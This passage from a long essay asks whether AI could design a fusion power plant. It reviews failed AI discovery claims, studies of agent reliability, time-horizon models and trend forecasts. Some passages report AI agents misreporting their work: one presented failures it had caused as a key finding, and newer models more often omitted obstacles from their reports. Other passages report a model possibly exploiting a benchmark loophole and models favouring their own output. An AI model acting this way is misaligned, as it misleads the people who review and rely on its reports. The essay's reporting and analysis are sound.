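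That is encouraging, but the trial's main purpose was to test safety, and the groups were so small that the ranges of uncertainty overlap. Some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhea. Insilico had announced the molecule in early 2021, more than four years before these results appeared. Doctors still needed a larger and longer trial to know whether the drug works. Even if better AI had produced the molecule in an afternoon, the patients would have had to take it for 12 weeks.

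### Claims that failed

In late 2023 two teams announced large advances in materials. Google DeepMind's GNoME predicted about 380,000 new stable crystals. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, made 41 supposedly new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days, according to Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and more software analysed the X-ray patterns to identify the products.

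Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined those patterns in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the predicted crystal had different metals in fixed positions, but the real powder was probably a known compound in which the metals are mixed at random. The A-Lab's team defended the work as a demonstration of automated synthesis. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined a sample of GNoME's crystals and found little evidence that any were at once new, credible and useful.

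A later project had the same problem. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that MatterGen, a model that generates crystals with requested properties, had proposed a hard material that a laboratory then made. Its measured stiffness was within 20% of the target. But the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that the material was a disordered compound known since the 1970s and already in MatterGen's training data.

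*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, posted in late 2024 by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that scientists at a large company who received an AI tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Leading economists praised the paper. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research, and asked for the paper's removal. AI did not cause this failure, but the paper's results had been among the most striking evidence that AI speeds up industrial research.

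In October 2025 an OpenAI executive posted that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, when it had actually found solutions in published papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. The executive deleted the post. The mistake was easy to make. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the site changed 111 problems from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that some of those had also been solved years earlier.

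In January 2026, a system called Aristotle produced a Lean proof for an Erdős problem. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture about geometry that Bloom had just listed among the ten most important. This result came seven months after the embarrassing false claim, and it is more important than what was claimed then. Materials science has had no comparable turnaround that is as easy to verify, and a new crystal cannot be checked in Lean.

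In the Erdős case, the solutions were correct and only the claim of novelty was wrong. Checkers rarely test novelty. Novelty matters a great deal for scientific credit but hardly at all for a fusion plant, since an engineer could still use a solution to tritium recovery that came from a forgotten paper. The A-Lab's mistake is more worrying for engineers, because an automated checker misidentified the material in the furnace.

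### Does AI only recombine known work?

Skeptics often argue that AI only rearranges what people have already discovered. Much of the evidence fits this description. One route to the exotic spheres uses Morrison's modules, and Alpöge's search combined two existing ideas. The formulas that answered Grad's question in fusion theory began from a solution published in 1968. Leech and colleagues note that the October paper on the Riemann hypothesis describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

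In biology, Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on a language model, took two days in early 2025 to propose how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years establishing the same mechanism but had not yet published it. Penadés later told *New Scientist* that the separate parts of the answer were already in print and the system had put them together.

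But the argument also assumes that recombination cannot produce anything very important, and the Riemann hypothesis is a counterexample. Mathematicians also recombine ideas, as Roman Sauer explains in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Sauer's favorite trick, which he had used in a paper with a colleague, replaces one geometric object with another from a different field. OpenAI's model applied it to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative".

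Skeptics have better evidence for the narrower claim that AI is poor at choosing questions. People came up with the Riemann hypothesis, the Erdős problems and all 50 questions in TheoPhysEval. Buzzard told Roytburg in July that when people try to get machines to ask questions, the results are boring, obviously true or obviously false. Chandra and colleagues had a similar impression in October.

This weakness matters less for fusion than for pure science. The main question is already known, and the Department of Energy publishes lists of the smaller ones. Engineering also depends heavily on combining known parts. A plant that used an existing alloy, a known coolant and a plasma shape from an old paper would be a major success if it produced cheap electricity. But an AI designer would need to notice when it was asking the wrong question. For example, the best response to a failing divertor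 might be to change the plasma rather than improve the divertor. The evidence on whether agents can do this is mostly anecdotal.

### Does success in mathematics predict success elsewhere?

Optimists extrapolate in the opposite direction, from theorems to science in general. The physics results partly support them, because nobody built a separate system for TheoPhysEval and the same general-purpose agents handled quantum fields, biological physics and fluid flow. Their ability is clearly broader than skill at one type of puzzle.

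In August, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compared the rates of public discovery in several fields and looked for a change after AI became useful. The rate rose sharply in software security, where researchers reported 39 flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in roughly the first seven months of 2026, compared with six in all of 2025. Mathematics seemed to have sped up, though this was hard to measure. Seven measures of progress in algorithms, such as how fast programs solve scheduling problems or how well they play chess, showed no clear change, even though a computer can score all of them.

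One of the seven flat measures, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is already out of date. This exponent sets how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices. The record had barely improved since 2010 and stood at about 2.37. In October, OpenAI published a method that lowered it to 2.25, according to Maier (2026) in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

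Still, the comparison shows that progress is not always rapid even when results are easy to check. The possible reasons it gives include how much money people spend on AI in a field, how hard the field is for language models, and how much companies keep secret. An automatic score can also mislead. In one claimed record for training a small image classifier, the AI may have exploited a loophole in the rules. A design agent could exploit errors in a plant simulator in the same way.

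The evidence from outside mathematics and physics is harder to use. The hurricane model, the virus designer and the antibiotic generator learned from data in their own fields, and did not improve because of language models' progress in mathematics. Their success supports the idea that AI is useful in science, but does not show that mathematical skill carries over to other fields. A fairer test would be whether a general-purpose agent could propose materials, direct the experiments and repeatedly beat an experienced laboratory on the same budget, with outside chemists identifying the products.

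So AI's success in mathematics probably predicts its success in other work that people can define precisely and check on a computer, with some exceptions and delays. It is a much weaker guide to fields where the answer depends on measurements nobody has made.

### Which kind of problem is fusion design?

Fusion design contains every kind of problem described above, in very unequal amounts. The times in the table are rough.

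| How people check an answer | Time per check | Fusion work of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Up to a day | Whether a type of plasma equilibrium can exist |
| Calculation or simulation | Seconds to days | Plasma shapes, coil fields and forces, neutron counts |
| Measurement on a running machine | Milliseconds to days | Plasma control on existing tokamaks |
| Laboratory tests on samples | Weeks to months | Superconductors, corrosion, tritium seeping into metal |
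| Long service under plant conditions | Years | Walls under fusion neutrons, complete blankets, maintenance |

Formal proof can settle very little of a fusion plant's design, but calculation can settle much more, and the calculations closely resemble those in TheoPhysEval. An agent that can simulate flow over a plate can presumably simulate liquid salt in a pipe. The main difference is that TheoPhysEval had trustworthy reference answers, while the best available reference for turbulence in a burning plasma is another simulation.

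Plasma control resembles hurricane forecasting in that events are frequent, records are good and results come quickly. But DeepMind could train its hurricane model on thousands of past storms, whereas a new fusion power plant would start with no records of its own. Its first operators would have to rely on data from less powerful experiments.

Whether success rates as low as those in biology would be acceptable for materials depends on how easily each design can be tested. King and colleagues could accept failure in 95% of their designs because each test was small and cheap. A laboratory can likewise test hundreds of steel samples for corrosion, but it cannot build 300 blankets to find the 16 that work. AI would have to be right far more often about a blanket than it was about viruses, or find ways to test the doubtful parts separately.

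Designing a whole fusion plant looks more like developing a drug than proving a theorem, because AI can make the early design much faster but a slow trial still decides whether it works. The equations for magnetic fields and neutrons are far more dependable than any model of the human body, so a fusion design should reach its trial with fewer undiscovered problems than a drug does, although each would cost much more to fix.

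## How reliable are AI systems on long pieces of work?

On a project as long as designing a fusion plant, how often an AI system makes mistakes and whether anyone catches them matter more than its best result. A mathematician can use a model that fails on nine problems out of ten and publish the solution to the tenth, but a fusion plant's designers need thousands of calculations about magnets, coolant, shielding and tritium to all be right in the same machine.

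Suppose an agent has to estimate a blanket's breeding ratio, the number of tritium nuclei it makes for each one the plasma burns. The ratio has to be above 1. The agent can fail in at least five ways:

- It gives a wrong answer, such as 1.1 when the true ratio is 0.95.
- It gives inconsistent answers, with 1.1 on one run and 0.95 on the next.
- It makes an error, such as confusing two units, and does not detect it.
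- It shows poor judgment about what matters, perhaps by refining the third decimal place while ignoring the gaps that pipes leave in the blanket.
- It writes an incomplete report, which leaves out a missing data file and the guess it used instead.

Repeating the calculation would expose the inconsistency, but not a mistake that the agent makes every time. An agent can also show poor judgment even when all its calculations are correct, and an incomplete report makes all the other failures harder to find.

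### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Most benchmarks use questions with one correct answer, so they mainly detect wrong answers. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, looks for other kinds of failure by giving models jobs that its own employees do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders mark the work against a list of things they would expect from a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

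In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. None met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

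The October round includes an example of how such work fails. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra set too low a limit on how much text those models could produce, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An agent in a fusion project could similarly give a turbulence code too little computing time and report that the plasmas in the unfinished runs were unstable, and engineers might then drop a good design.

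Epoch's scores are limited evidence because the sample is small and the standard partly reflects one organization's taste in charts and prose. A score of 65% also doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the job, since it may have satisfied the easier items on the list. But the scores could understate what models can do if Epoch removes the tasks they can complete and keeps the ones they fail. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

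The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a larger test with similar results, the Remote Labor Index, which includes computer-aided design and architecture. Human judges compare an agent's work on real freelance projects with a paid professional's. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. The improvement is fast, but Fable 5 still fell short on about five projects in six.

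Judgment seems to be a common weakness. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, asked models to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not consider any of these tests useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the remaining gaps are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and are therefore harder to describe. They are presumably also harder for a reviewer to spot, because it takes an expert to see that an agent has run the wrong experiment, whereas anyone can check whether a reference exists.

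OpenAI has measured incomplete reporting directly. When it introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it said that they took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, so the fault may be fairly easy to fix. But users had to discover that a better model had got worse at reporting obstacles.

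An agent can also lose information by accident during a long session. It can keep only a limited amount of text in view, so it periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it acknowledged that a summary can lose the details of why an earlier fix failed. OpenAI's remedy is to have the agent keep separate notes that it can consult later.

### Does reliability improve as fast as accuracy?

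In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research questions and 26 simulated requests to an airline's customer service. Each model attempted every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some of the models' tools fail. Afterwards they asked each model how confident it was.

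Their measure of consistency shows why accuracy is not enough. If an agent succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If one agent always solves the same 60% of tasks and another has a 60% chance on every task, both are 60% accurate, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.04. Engineers could learn which jobs to give the first agent, but they would have to check everything the second one did.

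Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the research questions. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task. The agents coped well with broken tools but could still go wrong when someone reworded a request. Newer models broke rules less often than older ones, and in customer service their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

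The agents have become better calibrated, meaning that their reported confidence is closer to how often they are right. But an agent that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence scores don't help a reviewer find the wrong answers. The agents' ability to tell good answers from bad ones improved in customer service but not noticeably on the research questions, where some of the most recent models did worse. A plant's engineers would need this ability more than calibration if they had a thousand calculations to review and time to recheck only fifty.

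Optimists can object that models will become reliable if they keep getting more accurate. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but reply that current models are far from perfect and that researchers keep setting harder tasks. The formula gives both sides some support, because high accuracy does bring consistency, but only when accuracy is close to perfect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its attempts at each task has a consistency of only 0.64, compared with 0.96 for one that succeeds on 99%.

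The study is limited because the newest models it tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than the ones Epoch tested in November, and because it used only one agent program for each set of tasks. Two of its six authors, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argue that change will be slow, and their case is stronger if reliability lags behind accuracy. But anybody can repeat the measurements, and a company that has solved the reliability problem could show it by publishing the same scores.

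### A half-life for AI agents

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a very simple model of this, in which an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task. As with time horizons, task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need.

Let *T* be the agent's 50% time horizon. A task of length 2*T* is like two tasks of length *T* in a row, so the chance of success is one in four, and for 3*T* it is one in eight. For a task of any length *t*,

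chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with *T* as the half-life. Rearranging it gives the longest task that an agent can complete with a chosen success rate *p*:

*t* = *T* × log₂(1/*p*)

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the 50% horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. With *T* = 27, the 80% horizon is 0.322 × 27, or about 8.7 hours. The 99% horizon is 0.0145 × 27 hours, or about 23 minutes, and the 99.9% horizon is just over two minutes. An agent with an even chance of finishing more than three days' work can therefore be trusted only with short tasks if they require 99% reliability.

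The formula implies that an agent left alone to design a plant would almost certainly fail. An engineer works about 2,000 hours a year, and the agent's chance of working that long without a fatal mistake is 2^(−2000/27), or about one in 20 billion trillion. No one should take that number literally, but it shows why a project of this size depends on finding and correcting mistakes.

### Does the chance of failure stay constant?

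Ord had some evidence for a constant failure rate. On METR's tasks, his curve fitted the results about as well as METR's own, with one fewer adjustable number. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, his curve predicted an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

Human success rates did not fit the curve. They fell to about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half but were still above 20% on 12-hour tasks, whereas a constant failure rate would have brought them below 1%. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the data combined people of different ability, and the stronger ones would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

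Hamilton (2026) then tested a model in which the failure rate can change as the task goes on. It adds a number *k* to the formula:

chance of success = 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if it is below 1, the agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model. Ord accepted the result, and his *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* gives a typical value of about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. Larger models failed less often overall, but their *k* was no closer to the human value.

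A failure rate that falls as the work goes on could mean that agents that get through the early stages have understood the task. It could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Agents tend to fail early on hard tasks, so the remaining attempts are mostly at easy ones, and the average failure rate falls even if the rate within each task is constant.

METR uses a different curve again. As METR (2026) sets it out, the longest task an agent can complete with success rate *p* is

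*t* = *T* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

where β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figures imply a β of about 1. Hamilton compared this curve with his own on 14 models, and each fitted seven of them better.

The three curves in the table all give a 50% chance at 27 hours, and differ greatly elsewhere.

| Assumption about failure | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance of finishing a 108-hour task |
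|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 6% |
| METR's curve with β = 1 | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes | 20% |
| Falling rate with *k* = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds | 20% |

If the failure rate falls during a task, agents are better at very long tasks than the half-life model predicts and worse at short ones. Ord now calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". The values of *k* and β also come from older models, and the latest models may follow a different curve.

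For fusion, the reason agents fail matters more than the choice of curve. In the half-life model, a long task is a series of short ones, and an agent that fails at any of them fails the whole task. If that is right, engineers can divide a design into small pieces, check each one and fix those that are wrong. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another explanation that fits about as well. It treats each attempt as a chess game between the agent and the task, with longer tasks as stronger opponents. If long tasks are simply harder, perhaps because they need an idea the agent doesn't have, checking each step won't supply it. Hamilton notes that length and difficulty are almost indistinguishable in METR's data, so the data can't show which explanation is correct.

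Real engineering is probably less forgiving than these tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the whole result instead of using an automatic score.

### What a good checker can do

If an agent gets each step of a 1,000-step calculation right 99.9% of the time, the chance that every step is right is about 37% (0.999^1,000). If a checker catches 99% of the errors and the agent corrects them, the chance of an error at each step falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, and the chance that the whole calculation is right rises to about 99%.

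In theory, the same method could also make the year of engineering work feasible. With a half-life of 27 hours, an agent would make about 51 serious mistakes in 2,000 hours. A checker that caught 99% of them would leave half a mistake on average, with a 60% chance of leaving none. Catching 99.9% would raise that chance to 95%. Improving the checker can therefore help as much as improving the agent, and may be easier.

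This arithmetic helps explain why AI has done so well with proofs. Lean rejects every invalid step, so a model can be wrong most of the time and still finish with a valid proof. Agents that search for plasma shapes get a similar advantage from physics codes.

A checker can also raise false alarms. In the example of 1,000 steps, the agent makes one error on average, but a checker that wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps will raise about ten false alarms. These are a minor problem when a computer can repeat the step. They create a lot of work if an engineer has to investigate each one, and the engineer may start to ignore the alarms.

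### When checking fails

A checker must be able to catch mistakes that the agent misses. A second copy of the same model may have been trained on the same faulty textbook or use the same wrong value for a metal's strength. Suppose the checker misses half of the agent's errors for this reason and catches the rest. In the 1,000-step example, the chance of a correct result is then only about 61%. Asking the same checker again doesn't help, because it will miss the same errors.

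Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This suggests that AI systems' trouble seeing their own errors is a practical problem, although preferring their own output is different from being unable to see its errors. The A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory, is a closer example, because its own software confirmed discoveries that outside chemists later rejected.

Human-made checkers have faults too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer-service benchmark because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers marked as correct. The agents were more accurate on the remaining tasks than on the full set, and their confidence better matched their results, so some of their apparent unreliability came from errors in the benchmark.

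Engineers can adequately check some parts, such as the blanket, only by building them, and a failed test may not show which mistakes caused the failure. If a blanket cracks after a year of neutron bombardment, the cause may be the alloy, the weld, the coolant or a wrong temperature prediction, and engineers may have to build another blanket to find out. The calculation with the 99% checker assumes that somebody can find and correct each error before the next step depends on it, but the rest of the plant may already depend on the blanket by the time it fails.

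### People make mistakes too

Human engineers don't get every calculation right either. Some of the experts' solutions in *TheoPhysEval* were wrong, and readers of an early version of the Princeton paper found a mistake in its formula for consistency. Ord's half-life paper predicts that people with a constant failure rate would succeed on 6.25% of 12-hour tasks, but its own formula gives 0.4%. The error understates the gap between people's actual success rate and the predicted one, so correcting it strengthens the paper's argument.

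An AI model with a 50% success rate is not necessarily half as reliable as a person, because people also fail at some tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that METR measured how often people succeeded at its tasks, but usually reports AI time horizons at fixed success rates without comparing them to the human rates. On some tasks, an agent that fails half the time might be as reliable as the people who tried them.

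Engineering organizations expect mistakes and limit the damage in several ways. Other engineers review important calculations, ideally with different software. Designers add margins, so that a part that should carry a load of 100 can carry 150. If the real load is 120, the part still holds despite the 20% error. Prototypes reveal problems that reviews and margins didn't cover. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, for example, is building SPARC as a prototype before ARC.

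All of these methods could work for AI-written designs, but some would need to change. Reviewers would have to keep up with much more work. If agents produced 5,000 calculations in a day and each took ten minutes to check, one engineer would need about five months to review them all. Companies could use other models as reviewers, preferably from different developers, and have engineers check only the calculations the reviewers disagree on and those where an error would do the most harm. They could also plant deliberate errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. Margins are harder to increase, because thicker shielding leaves less room for the magnets or makes the machine bigger and more expensive.

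Skeptics can answer that the success of safety-critical work depends on rare errors, which these tests measure worst. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. An agent with a 27-hour half-life makes a serious mistake about every 39 hours on average. Most of those mistakes would not be catastrophic, but nobody has enough data to say how many would be. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell apart two failure models that both predict very few failures. In a fusion plant, one wrong number about a magnet support or a tritium seal could matter more than thousands of correct ones. Average benchmark scores are little help in estimating the risk of such an error, and a higher average does not necessarily mean a lower risk.

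Optimists reply that organizations already build reliable things from unreliable people. Aircraft designers make mistakes more often than once in a billion hours, but aviation achieved its safety record because people checked one another's work, tested parts until they broke, installed backups and investigated accidents. On this view, an AI model only needs to be about as good as the engineer it replaces, as long as those safeguards stay in place.

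That reply is persuasive where independent checks exist, as they do for much of the work on magnets, plasma shapes and neutron calculations. It is weaker for blankets and walls, because there are no fusion power plants to learn from, whereas aviation learned from a long history of flights and accidents. But this lack of data limits human designers as much as AI. Another point in the skeptic's favor is that copies of one model may all make the same mistake, whereas a team of people with different training probably won't.

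Reliability matters most when an AI system is the sole designer. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents need to be more reliable the more independently they work, and that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. When an AI is a collaborator, its work goes through an engineering organization that already knows how to look for mistakes. A sole designer would have to arrange its own reviews, decide which doubts to test by experiment, and accept a reviewer's design when it was better than its own.

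## How far can the recent pace of progress be extrapolated?

AI that is too unreliable to design a fusion plant in 2026 could be good enough a few years later if it improves quickly. The best-known data on the pace of improvement come from METR, which finds that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, time horizons would reach the length of a large engineering project in the early 2030s. This extrapolation depends on several assumptions, some much weaker than others.

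### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method, using 170 tasks, nearly all in software and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking out a particular type of file from four names, takes a person three seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

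Skilled professionals spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts at these tasks. A task's length is usually the average time of their successful attempts. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and software scored the results. METR estimates each model's horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures. An agent with a 27-hour horizon may take much less than 27 hours to finish a task of that length.

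The time horizon METR measures depends on which people it times. In a small test on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. Engineers who have spent years on one fusion machine resemble the maintainers, so a 27-hour horizon might correspond to only 1.5 to 5 hours of their work.

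### The trend so far

From 2019 to early 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. The doubling time then shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. The latest figure from Kinniment and colleagues is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

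The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026, which implies a doubling every 4.2 months, somewhat slower than the headline rate. The comparison is rough because METR measured the later figure on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The doubling time seems fairly robust to how analysts handle the data. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and each variation changed it by less than 10%. The horizons were less certain, and could be 2.3 times too high or too low. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

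Some doublings in task length are harder than others, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with each doubling. Models therefore needed little improvement to achieve some of their early doublings. This matters less for an extrapolation that starts at 27 hours, but nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily for tasks that take months.

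METR also warns that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. When it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the current rate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the tests had few very long tasks, that staff had often estimated rather than measured how long those tasks take people, and that the best models were solving nearly everything. Longer tests are expensive because timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours, for example, would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

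Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, shows rapid progress of a different kind. The best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues introduced the test in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 used tools, so the improvement does not come only from better knowledge and reasoning. The first score was also low by design, because the exam's makers had removed questions that the best models of the time could answer, as Kwa and colleagues point out. A percentage cannot keep doubling, so the exam gives no basis for forecasts about longer work.

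### Extending the line to a design project

Time horizons can be extrapolated because they have no upper limit. If *H* is the horizon a project needs, in hours, then

doublings needed = log₂(*H* / 27)

Reaching a horizon of one person-year (about 2,000 hours) takes log₂(2,000/27), or 6.2 doublings, which is about 22 months at 3.6 months each.

Nobody has measured how much work a complete plant design would take. Suppose it takes 1,000 person-years, or 200 engineers working for five years. That is two million hours, which is 16.2 doublings away. Those doublings would take just under five years at the recent rate, and more than nine years at the older rate of seven months per doubling.

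Both results are for a 50% chance of success. Under the half-life model, which assumes a constant failure rate, the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. Reaching the same horizon with a 99% chance of success therefore takes log₂(69), or 6.1, more doublings, which adds 22 months at the faster rate and 43 months at the slower one.

| Size of task | Chance of success | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
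|---|---|---|---|
| One person-year | 50% | 1.9 years | 3.6 years |
| One person-year | 99% | 3.7 years | 7.2 years |
| 1,000 person-years | 50% | 4.9 years | 9.4 years |
| 1,000 person-years | 99% | 6.7 years | 13 years |

Counting from November 2026, the larger project would come within reach between the autumn of 2031 and late 2039. If the design took 10,000 person-years instead of 1,000, the date would be only one year later at the faster rate and two years later at the slower one. If the horizon is 2.3 times too high, the delay would be four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one.

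The demand for reliability works in a similar way. Each additional nine (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) requires another 3.3 doublings, which take a year at the faster rate. The unreliability of today's agents is therefore a good reason not to use them alone today, but it does not show that a capable AI designer is decades away. To show that, a skeptic also needs to argue that the doubling will slow down or that it does not apply to this type of work.

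The table assumes that horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, that agents fail at a constant rate during a task, that designing a plant resembles the tasks METR uses, and that the work never has to wait for anything. The last assumption is false for a fusion plant because testing a blanket, unlike METR's tasks, requires work away from a computer. The table therefore applies at best to a design on paper.

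### Will horizons keep doubling at the same rate?

A seven-year trend deserves more trust than one that has lasted a few months. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated that if the jump to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, reflected a doubling time of one month, seven more doublings would raise the time horizon from 87 hours to 11,136 hours by the end of 2026. That is more than five years of full-time work, and the article called it unlikely. With a month of the year left, METR's time horizon for public models is 27 hours, although on different tasks.

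The best reason to expect growth to continue is that it has not depended only on bigger computers. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capability. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and can see figures that outsiders can only estimate. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and public estimates have typically been too high. If models can improve greatly without much larger training runs, a shortage of chips would slow progress less than many people assumed.

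But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Computing power is hard to increase quickly, since new chip factories and power stations take years to build and somebody has to pay for them. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing and has to triple that every year to keep up the pace. After five years it would be spending $2.4 trillion a year. Either revenue would have to grow enormously or more of the progress would have to come from better algorithms.

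Some of the recent speedup may also come from a change that developers can make only once. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of capabilities rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Around the same time, developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. A developer that raises reinforcement learning from 1% of its computing budget to 50% increases it fiftyfold, but can then at most double it unless the whole budget grows.

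Companies might also slow down on purpose. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that they agree on capability limits and cross each one only when they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's data on how well its models predict text, which is one possible basis for the limits, and described the drawbacks of using this measure. If companies adopted such limits, the five-year figure would be too short even if the technical trend could have continued.

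### Does the cost of reliability stay the same?

The figure of 6.1 doublings assumes a constant failure rate, which the data on AI agents do not support well. A falling failure rate fits recent models better, and under that assumption reaching 99% would take 10.2 doublings, or about three years at the faster rate and six at the slower one. METR's own curve gives 6.6 doublings, close to the half-life model's 6.1.

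Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for more dependable work, at an 80% success rate, grew about as fast as the horizon at 50%. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter, but doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 days at 50%. They had too few tasks to measure horizons confidently even at 95%. The claim that 99% horizons are also doubling every few months is therefore an extrapolation from much lower success rates. The slow gains in consistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured are a reason to doubt it.

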